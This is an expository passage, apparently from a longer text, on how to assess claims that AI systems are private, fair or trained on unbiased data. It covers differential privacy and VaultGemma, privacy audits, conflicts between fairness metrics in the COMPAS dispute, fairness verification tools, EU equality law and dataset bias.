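The survey can still estimate the share p of the population who would truthfully say yes. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 35 per cent answering "yes" suggests that p is about 20 per cent. A single answer reveals much less. Someone who knows the 20 per cent figure and hears a neighbour say "yes" should raise their estimate of the probability that the neighbour's truthful answer is yes from 20 to 43 per cent, so the neighbour can still plausibly deny it.

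Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the researcher asks the same person ten times, with new coin flips each time, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and ε is about 11. A company therefore has to add up the privacy loss from everything it releases about the same people. The guarantee holds whatever other data an attacker has, and no later processing of the output can weaken it.

### How private training works

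Training improves a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers that indicates how to change the weights to do better on that example. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this step. DP-SGD clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C. It then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to the sum.

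Clipping limits the length of each record's gradient to C. Without this limit, an unusual record could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. With it, adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, so the developer can scale the noise to C. A separate calculation combines the privacy loss from all the training steps into a single ε and δ.

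A differential privacy proof applies to the training procedure. A solver can check a robustness claim from a network's weights, but nobody can determine the privacy parameter ε from a finished model's weights, because the same weights could have come from training with or without noise. A customer has to trust the developer's account of the training or find other evidence for it.

### What customers may understand by "private"

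Brundage and colleagues use the claim that "user data is kept private" to show how experts and customers can misunderstand each other. In a footnote, they describe what people might reasonably expect: access to a dataset should let nobody learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee, which limits, to a degree set by ε, what anyone can learn about whether the person was in the dataset.

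Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so under differential privacy it has not leaked his information. A trained model can cause the same kind of harm. Suppose it learns from a million patients that a certain combination of prescriptions nearly always means HIV. Anyone who knows a colleague's prescriptions can use the model to infer the diagnosis, even if the colleague's record was never in the training data.

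A better theorem can't close this gap, because only a useless dataset could guarantee that nobody learns anything about anyone. Someone who believed that everybody has two left feet would learn from any accurate database of feet that they were wrong about every person alive. Differential privacy addresses only the harm that comes from taking part, which is what a person needs to know when deciding whether to hand over a record. That is a strong reason to use the definition, but it doesn't help the colleague with HIV, who never had a choice about whether to take part.

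The theorem also covers only what the training procedure releases. The company still holds the original records, and a dishonest employee or a hacker may be able to read them. Protecting the records requires other measures, such as access controls, secure enclaves (isolated areas of a chip) or federated learning, in which phones train on their own data and send back only updates to the model.

Language raises a further problem because people write about each other, and some post others' home addresses to harm them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues for a stricter standard, under which a user's data could never appear, or be inferable, outside the context where the user expected it. If five friends discuss a woman's divorce in their own messages, the news is in five records, none of which is hers. Private training limits the influence of each message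 separately, so the model may still learn what the five have in common. Whatever the value of ε, private training can't distinguish a secret that many people have repeated from a fact that everyone is free to know.

### Which unit VaultGemma protects

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, but the developer decides what counts as a record. A film service could protect each rating or each viewer's entire history, and both would meet the definition.

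*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's one-billion-parameter model of the same name as the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. The paper states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one, so the choice of unit greatly affects what the guarantee protects.

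A person's writing can fill more than one sequence. The training mixture also included some documents up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. Under the general rule for groups of records, a passage that appears in seven sequences has an ε of 14 instead of 2. The permitted ratio rises from about 7 to about 1.2 million, and δ grows to roughly one in 8,000. For someone whose posts are spread over a hundred sequences, ε would be 200, which is no meaningful guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the actual leakage is smaller, though it may be far smaller.

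Sinha and colleagues separately tested whether VaultGemma copies its training text. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model they tested, all trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of the text. VaultGemma reproduced none, even when they counted near copies. This is also reassuring about repeated documents, although the test can't detect facts revealed in different words.

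OpenDP's rule of thumb is that δ should be at most 1/n², where n is the number of records. VaultGemma's δ is far larger, at about one in nine billion, which is close to 1/n because its dataset of 13 trillion tokens makes about 12.7 billion sequences. The rule exists because a procedure that picked one record at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Google trained VaultGemma with bell-curve noise, whose protection weakens gradually instead of failing this way, so its δ is less alarming than the rule suggests. But a reader has to know how the model was trained to conclude this, because the published ε and δ alone don't rule out a procedure that exposes a whole record.

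A guarantee may cover only one stage of training. Many developers take a model that someone else trained without privacy and apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on their own data, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does for code completion. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from the original data. VaultGemma avoids this problem, but Google built its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, without differential privacy.

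### How large ε should be

A proof is equally valid whether ε is 0.1 or 100, so a developer can't use it to choose the value. According to OpenDP, theorists often recommend about 1. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found a median ε of 0.1 in academic work, 2.7 in commercial uses and 5.8 in government and non-profit ones.

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent or 1 per cent chance that a certain record was in the data. The table, which ignores δ, gives the highest probability the attacker could justify after seeing the output.

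| ε | Where it comes from | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Academic median | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | Theorists' usual advice | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | VaultGemma, one sequence | 88% | 6.9% |
| 2.7 | Commercial median | 94% | 13% |
| 5.8 | Government and non-profit median | 99.7% | 77% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the units differ and some organisations state a daily ε, which adds up over time. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* explains that practitioners have struggled to develop best practices because they can rarely see others' choices. The registry is meant to make those choices public.

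Developers have a strong incentive to choose a large ε, because a smaller one requires more noise, which makes models worse. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. On a trivia test, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a non-private Gemma model of the same size.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found that private models produce more false statements than non-private ones. They fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products too recent for it to know, and then had it write articles on those products. An automated checker rated 37.7 per cent of its statements as correct after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning the figure was 33.8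 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, about the same as for the original model, which had never seen the articles. The private models made up facts in place of the rare ones they had failed to learn. A developer building a model for a hospital might therefore have to weigh patients' privacy against the accuracy of their discharge summaries.

### Auditing the code behind the proof

A programming error can remove the privacy protection without any obvious symptom, because a model trained with too little noise only seems to perform unusually well. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) call the pitfalls of putting the mathematics into practice "privacy hazards". Auditors test for these hazards empirically by attacking the training procedure.

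An auditor trains some models with a particular record and others without it, then tries to tell which are which. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the record that the attack correctly identifies, and FPR the share of the others that it wrongly flags. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging this gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the bound is higher than the ε that the developer claimed, the claim is false.

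Tramèr and colleagues tested the privacy claim of a new training method. Models trained with its published code recognised handwritten digits with 98.9 per cent accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the standard set of digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one deliberately mislabelled image. Their attack flagged a model as trained with the image if the model's error on that image fell below a threshold. It correctly flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrongly flagged 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false alarms could have correctly flagged only about 216 models. After a generous allowance for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

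The code divided by the batch size one time too many, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar errors in other software. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

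An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because a better attack might have succeeded. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, introduced in 2023, shows how large a fault can go unnoticed. <br>

The *Tight Auditing* experiments used code with a claimed ε of 1.27 and gradually reduced the noise. The usual analysis did not detect the violation even when the true ε could be as high as 2.17, while a fuller analysis of the attack's two error rates detected it at 1.57.

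Retraining a large language model thousands of times is infeasible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a method that needs only one run. A coin flip decides whether each of many test records is included in the training data, and the auditor then guesses which ones were. This takes far less compute than repeated retraining but gives looser bounds. In one example, 1,439 of 1,510 guesses were correct, which showed only that ε was at least 2.675, while the proved upper limit was 4.38.

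Auditors can find errors more directly when they can see the code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which auditors run a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers and holding the noisy outputs fixed. Anything else that changes between the runs must come from the private data. The auditors also measure how much that record changes each quantity before the program adds noise, and compare the change with the limit assumed in the code.

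An audit of 12 open-source libraries found 13 violations. One program removed extreme values from the data but then computed its result from the original version. Another could set its noise to zero. A third used its privacy budget twice but reported only one use. A fourth had the wrong limit, which someone apparently introduced when moving the original research code, where the limit was correct, to a new package.

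Cebere and colleagues found no violation in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise. This modestly supports Google's claim, since the tests were not exhaustive and Google wrote its own code for sampling the batches. Outsiders can download VaultGemma's weights, but they can't audit its ε in the same way. They would have to repeat a training run that used 2,048 specialised chips, on data they don't have, or have placed test records in the data before Google began training.

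## Claims that a system is fair

A company that calls its hiring or lending system fair usually supports the claim with statistics about how the system treats different groups. A program can sometimes prove that such statistics are correct. But researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness, and a system that meets one of them often can't meet another.

### Four definitions

Most definitions of fairness concern a system that predicts whether a person has some outcome, such as a loan default or a new arrest. Y is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else. Ŷ is the system's prediction, also 1 or 0, and G is the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A for whom the system predicts the outcome.

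Demographic parity, another name for statistical parity, requires that share to be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The moral idea behind statistical parity is that groups should receive opportunities or burdens in equal proportion. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes this as suitable for jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting crime. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out that a company can achieve parity and still treat individuals badly. For example, it could interview the least qualified members of a minority and then cite their failure as a reason not to hire from that group.

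Equal error rates require the system to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The first line compares false positive rates, the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. The second compares false negative rates, the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) justifies these comparisons on the grounds that people who behave the same way deserve the same treatment. For example, a defendant who will not reoffend has done nothing to earn a higher risk score than a similar defendant from another group.

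Equal predictive value requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Calibration is the corresponding requirement for a system that gives a score S instead of a yes or no:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s

One definition of fairness requires a prediction to mean the same thing regardless of whom it is about. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one race and 40 per cent for another, a judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

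Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues express the old principle of treating like cases alike as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probability of each decision for person x, D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If d is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The definition generalises differential privacy, with people in place of datasets. But it can't be applied until somebody specifies d, and Dwork and colleagues describe justifying d as one of the hardest parts of their approach.

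### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a system predicts an outcome for 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. The outcome is more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People without it | 500 | 800 |
| Correct positive predictions | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong positive predictions | 100 | 40 |
| Share of people with the outcome whom the system finds | 80% | 80% |
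| Share of positive predictions that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 50% | 20% |

The system has equal predictive value and equal false negative rates for both groups, but a person without the outcome is four times as likely to receive a wrong positive prediction in group A as in group B. The system also fails demographic parity.

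Chouldechova's identity explains why. Let p be the base rate (the share of a group that has the outcome), PPV the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The derivation starts with the correct positive predictions, which make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of these, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong positive predictions. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly predicted positive, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 per cent for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no wrong positive predictions or no correct ones.

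A developer can close the gap in false positive rates only by creating a gap in another measure. If the developer lowers A's rate to 5 per cent and keeps the predictive value the same, the system finds only 100 of the 500 people in A with the outcome. Raising B's rate to 20 per cent without finding more people with the outcome adds 120 false positives, so only half of B's positive predictions are right.

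Kleinberg and colleagues prove a parallel result for scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that within each group, a score equals the share of people receiving it who have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the outcome do too. All three conditions can hold only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the system predicts perfectly.

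A short calculation proves it. Let p be a group's base rate, u the average score of people with the outcome, and v the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. If u is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = v/(1 − u). Since u and v are the same for both groups, their base rates are equal. If u is 1, v must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

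The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes two common responses, relaxing the definitions and prioritizing some over others. Relaxing them has limited value, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

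A system can apply the same standard to everyone and still have unequal error rates. Suppose the system in the table is given everyone's exact chance of having the outcome. Everyone it flags has an 80 per cent chance, while those it doesn't flag have a 20 per cent chance in group A and a 5 per cent chance in group B. Flagging anyone in either group whose chance is above 50 per cent would, on average, produce the numbers in the table. That is a serious argument against making equal error rates a requirement of fairness in every case. However, the 100 people wrongly flagged in group A are no better off for it, and real systems can only estimate these chances.

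### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores American defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that its predictions of reoffending were right at roughly the same rate for black defendants (63 per cent) and white defendants (59 per cent). But among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 28 per cent of black defendants as low risk, compared with 48 per cent of white defendants.

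ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that it was fair because it had equal predictive value for both groups, and other researchers found that it was well calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed that both sides' statistics were broadly right. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

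Putting ProPublica's predictive values and false negative rates into the identity gives false positive rates of 44 and 23 per cent, almost exactly what the journalists found. But the difference in base rates doesn't explain the whole gap. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for both races, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but it was nearly twice that rate. The base rates are also based on arrests rather than crimes, so they partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

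### What a proof of fairness has to assume

A developer who wants to prove that a system is fair needs an argument with three premises:

1. Fairness in this setting consists in meeting metric M.
2. The system meets M on distribution D, a precise description of how often each kind of person occurs.
3. D matches the deployment distribution, the people the system will meet in use.

If all three are true, the system is fair. Only the second is a mathematical statement, and researchers have built tools that can prove it for small systems.

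*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, which takes a decision program and a "population model", a second program that describes the applicants. In one example, the decision program hires anyone who attended a top-five college or has enough experience to make up for a lower-ranked one. It never reads the applicant's ethnicity, but in the population model, members of a minority tend to attend colleges ranked five places lower.

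FairSquare translates both programs into a formula that describes every combination of ethnicity, college rank and experience that leads to a job. These combinations form a region in three-dimensional space. The tool fills the region with boxes and adds up the probabilities of an applicant falling inside each one, which gives a lower bound on the probability of the whole region. Doing the same for applicants who don't get the job gives an upper bound. With enough boxes, FairSquare proved that the ratio of the minority's hiring rate to everyone else's was below the chosen limit of 90 per cent. After a change that gave experience five times as much weight, it proved that the ratio was above 90 per cent.

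Albarghouthi and colleagues also tested 13 small programs that decide whether an employee gets a high salary. A program counted as fair if women got a high salary at more than 85 per cent of the rate for men. Each program was tested with three population models, giving 39 problems. FairSquare proved 21 fair and 11 unfair, and ran out of time on seven. The largest neural networks among the programs had only two neurons between input and output. A later tool, VeriFair, estimates the probabilities from random samples instead. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) acknowledges that this gives a weaker guarantee in theory, because VeriFair, unlike FairSquare, has a tiny chance of giving a wrong answer.

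FairSquare proved the same decision tree, which has four conditions, fair for a population in which people's attributes are independent of one another and unfair for two populations in which they are correlated. A certificate that doesn't specify the population is therefore incomplete, because changing the population can reverse the verdict.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) avoids the need for a population model by checking every possible input. It defines a network as individually fair if two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, always receive the same prediction. The tool compares two copies of the network. It divides the possible inputs into parts, removes neurons that are inactive throughout a part, and gives the remaining network to a solver. A proof for all inputs would hold for any group of applicants whose details fell within the permitted ranges.

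Biswas and Rajan tried this on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on data about bank customers, credit and income. An ordinary solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within half an hour each and three more within an hour. It found counterexamples in all 22 cases, so it certified no network for all inputs. It did certify parts of the input range, including 199 of 201 parts for one credit network when the protected attribute was sex.

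Those parts are not shares of the population, and a counterexample doesn't have to describe a typical person. One counterexample is an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week and whose predicted income changes with race. This refutes the claim that the network never uses race in its predictions, but it doesn't show how many people the fault affects. Finding such faults doesn't remove them, so *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead trains networks so that they are certifiably fair to individuals.

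Fairify's definition has a large gap because any model that doesn't take sex as an input satisfies it for sex. Changing an applicant's sex can't change such a model's prediction. The four-condition decision tree doesn't use sex as an input, so it meets the definition. But FairSquare proved the same tree unfair to women under two population models. Both results are mathematically correct, so a company could advertise the tree as "provably fair" while a critic had a proof that it was unfair.

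### When the population changes

A system that meets a group fairness metric on test data may fail it in use, even if the system stays the same. For example, the system in the table might move to a town where only 100 of 1,000 people in group B have the outcome. If it still correctly flags 80 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it makes 80 correct positive predictions and 45 wrong ones. Its predictive value for group B falls from 80 to 64 per cent, so the claim of equal predictive value, though true of the test data, is false in the new town.

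*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) offers a partial remedy, a method that certifies the worst value of a group fairness metric over a range of populations close to the test data. It measures closeness by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one population into the other. The developer no longer has to assume that the test data match deployment exactly, but must still choose how large the range is. Only data from deployment can show whether the actual users fall inside it.

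The match can also fail in other ways. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may have such different concerns about fairness that a tool designed for one is unsuitable for the other. The courts may disagree about what the tool should equalise, so describing the second court as a new mix of defendants doesn't capture the problem.

### Whether the metric measures fairness

The premise that fairness means meeting metric M is the hardest to support. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats it as a measurement problem that social scientists have long faced. Researchers cannot observe socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness directly, so they choose something measurable to stand for it, a choice called operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the idea.

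Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in over one month. This was a reasonable choice, but it could go wrong when two monthly paydays fell within the same one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could be treated as earning £2,000 a month and have their benefit cut. The system added the payments correctly, but the total overstated the person's monthly income.

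Jacobs and Wallach suggest several tests of validity that also apply to a fairness metric, including whether it covers all the relevant parts of fairness, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and whether using it has acceptable consequences. Metrics that compare rates between groups do badly on coverage because they omit past injustice and how an institution reaches its decisions. Jacobs and Wallach cite a philosopher's four accounts of equal opportunity, of which such metrics could capture at most one or two.

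Fairness is also harder to measure than income because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different ideas of fairness. Northpointe wanted a given score to mean the same thing for everyone, while ProPublica wanted the burden of errors to fall equally. Choosing between these ideas is a value judgment, and expressing it in formulas hides it from the defendants it affects.

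Some complaints of unfairness don't compare groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that a person was treated worse than others from the complaint that she was not treated as she should have been. A court that detained one defendant in five by lottery would satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates and individual fairness, but every detained defendant would still have a strong complaint.

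Selbst and colleagues add that fairness often depends on reasons and procedures, whereas the metrics measure only results. In American law, an employer may be free to fire a worker for one reason but not because of race, although the worker loses the job either way. Selbst and colleagues also object to treating the "80 per cent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as a definition of discrimination. The rule uses an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 80 per cent only begins the legal inquiry. The employer may answer that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the worker may then show that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative.

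### Why European equality law resists automation

European Union law is even harder to turn into a formula. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines how courts decide whether a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". The law sets no general threshold, and judges use phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". The European Court of Justice has found a disadvantage in cases where women made up 80, 87 or 89 per cent of the people affected. An adviser to the court thought that 60 per cent would probably be too few, but a smaller disparity can be enough if it has lasted a long time.

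Courts also differ over whom to compare. A Danish law required extra identification from borrowers born outside the EU, and the court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. A Swedish court accepted that a language requirement could disadvantage people who weren't Swedish, without requiring anyone to identify a specific ethnic group, but it found the requirement justified. In another case, an employer advertised that it would not hire immigrants. The court found discrimination without proof that anyone had been denied a job, because the advertisement was likely to deter people from applying. An audit of hiring decisions would miss the people it deterred, since it would cover only those who applied.

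Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the law, but they warn that if no metric has legal standing, a company that wants to discriminate can pick whichever metric makes its system look best. They therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence that judges would interpret. It compares a protected group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

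The answer can depend on which respect is chosen. Imagine a university with two departments, one of which admits 20 per cent of its applicants and the other 60 per cent, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 women apply to the first, 80 of 100 men apply to the second, and everyone else applies to the other department, the university admits 28 women and 52 men, even though there is no disparity within either department. Whether the lack of disparity within departments clears the university depends on why women apply where they do and why the department most of them choose has fewer places. This is a good reason to treat the statistic as evidence rather than a final judgement, as Wachter and colleagues intend.

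*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that moral assumptions often remain implicit in legal reasoning, as they do in fairness metrics. The case against automation is therefore that the law leaves part of the decision to an institution with the authority to make it, not that judges have a precise definition of fairness that engineers have failed to copy.

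### Language models add another measurement

An auditor can count the decisions a lending system gives applicants, but a language model produces text, so checking a claim such as "our assistant serves all groups equally well" requires some way to score the model's answers. Developers often use a second language model as the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to examine whether these judges' scores are stable when repeated, cover what they are supposed to measure and agree with other measurements of it.

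These questions matter for fairness because a judge's errors may differ between groups. Albarghouthi and colleagues mention automatic essay grading, where a program may mark down patterns of speech common in one ethnic group as poor style. A judge model with the same fault could score a chatbot lower for replying in a user's own dialect. The developer might then equalise average scores across groups by making the chatbot serve some users worse. Simple arithmetic would show that the averages were equal, but the fairness claim would depend on evidence about the judge, such as a comparison of its scores with ratings by speakers of the dialect.

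### The case for an explicit metric

Defenders of metrics can accept much of this criticism and reply that people can at least argue with an explicit metric. Banks and universities already decide who counts as similar to whom, often without saying how. Dwork and colleagues want such judgements to be public and open to continual revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose a similarity measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one. A rejected applicant could then object that the measure gives too much weight to postcode, which is easier than objecting to an unexplained decision.

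This is a strong argument for publishing the metric, but it depends on people being able to find the metric, understand it and get it changed. COMPAS did not meet these conditions. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) notes that the public has no access to the system or to its maker's reasons for preferring one measure of fairness over the others. The paper proposes an assurance case that sets out such reasons for others to review and contest. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret model meets a published metric, but it couldn't justify the choice of metric.

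The reply also supports a weaker claim than the original premise, which is that a metric may be a useful basis for argument even if meeting it is not what makes a system fair. People can check and dispute the claim that a tool's false positive rates differed by less than two percentage points between particular groups among last year's applicants. Calling the tool fair adds a judgement that the developer must support with separate evidence.

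### Evidence for choosing a metric

Part of the evidence for a metric's relevance is legal. American employers have a reason to report impact ratios, because regulators use them to decide which hiring tests to examine more closely. The law can make a metric relevant without making it sufficient to show that a system is fair, and a metric with legal standing in one country may have none in another.

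The views of the people affected are also evidence, including their views on which groups to compare. Jacobs and Wallach point out that categories such as race and gender vary between cultures and over time. They recommend asking people to describe themselves and warn against inferring their group from other data. Kaas and colleagues criticise the habit of considering only the person a prediction is about. In their example, a tool that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure can be unfair to the clinicians as well as the patients. Consultation can reveal that a developer has overlooked a group or a kind of harm. If the people consulted disagree, the developer still has to choose, and should report the disagreement along with the metric.

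A fairness metric also has to suit the purpose of the decision. If a program that screens job applications wrongly rejects a good candidate, that person's application ends, whereas if it wrongly passes a weak one, the employer holds an unnecessary interview. This is a reason to compare how often the program rejects qualified people from each group. Selbst and colleagues suggest that equal false positive rates may matter most in criminal justice, because false positives keep people locked up.

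Evidence about consequences can make this more precise. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every high-risk defendant a fixed longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the system in the table added ten months for everyone it flagged, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve 1.5 months more on average than those in group B. A court has to weigh this against the harm done by reoffenders whom the system misses. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone, a range wide enough to leave much room for disagreement.

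The effects also depend on what people do with the predictions. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are usually only loosely connected to what happens to people. Following up on the decisions therefore gives better evidence than the table alone.

The consequences of being flagged can also change. Some tools direct help, such as supervision meant to prevent reoffending, to the people they flag. If the system in the table did this, its worst errors would be missing people who needed help, and it misses 20 per cent of them in both groups. Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between metrics seems inescapable because researchers analyse one decision in isolation. A government can also try to reduce the difference in base rates, or make a positive prediction less harmful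 to the person flagged. Either would help the 100 people wrongly flagged in group A more than proving that the system met its metric would.

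## Claims that a dataset is unbiased

Developers often answer complaints about fairness by pointing to their data, which they may describe as "unbiased". They may even say that the system itself has no bias, as the face-recognition company IntelliVision advertised until an American regulator challenged it. "Unbiased" can mean at least four things, and a dataset that is unbiased in one sense may be badly biased in another.

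### Four meanings

A dataset is representative if each group makes up the same share of it as of some population. Nobody can check this until the developer names the population, since a set of photographs that is representative of people in Norway won't be representative of people in Nigeria.

"Unbiased" can mean that a dataset's labels are equally accurate for every group. A label is the answer that comes with an example, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. If radiologists mislabel 2 per cent of men's X-rays and 10 per cent of women's, a model trained on those labels will learn more mistakes about women.

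The target, the quantity a model learns to predict, may measure what matters. Choosing it raises the same problem of construct validity as choosing a fairness metric.

Finally, "unbiased" may mean that the data is free of the effects of past injustice. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that a disabled person may struggle to repay a loan because employers discriminated against them, and that a lender's records will then reflect that discrimination.

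A representative dataset with no labelling errors can still be biased in the last two senses. Suppose a firm wants a model to pick its future managers. Its data cover all 1,000 employees, so they match the workforce exactly. The model's target is whether the firm promoted each person, and every label is correct.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500 | 500 |
| Employees who would manage well | 120 | 80 |
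| Employees promoted, all from the row above | 90 | 40 |

The firm promoted three-quarters of the capable men but only half of the capable women, so a model that predicts promotion will tend to pass over capable women. The firm can't see this in its data because the data don't include the middle row.

Suppose the firm now gives everyone a fair trial as a manager and uses the results as the target. The target measures what matters, but 120 men and 80 women pass. If the gap exists because the firm spent years offering its management course mainly to men, the data still reflect an injustice. Whether the data are unsuitable for that reason depends on the decision they are used for. They would help the firm find someone to run a team next month, but using them to award places on next year's course would favour people who had already benefited from the training.

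### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a badly chosen target in software that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

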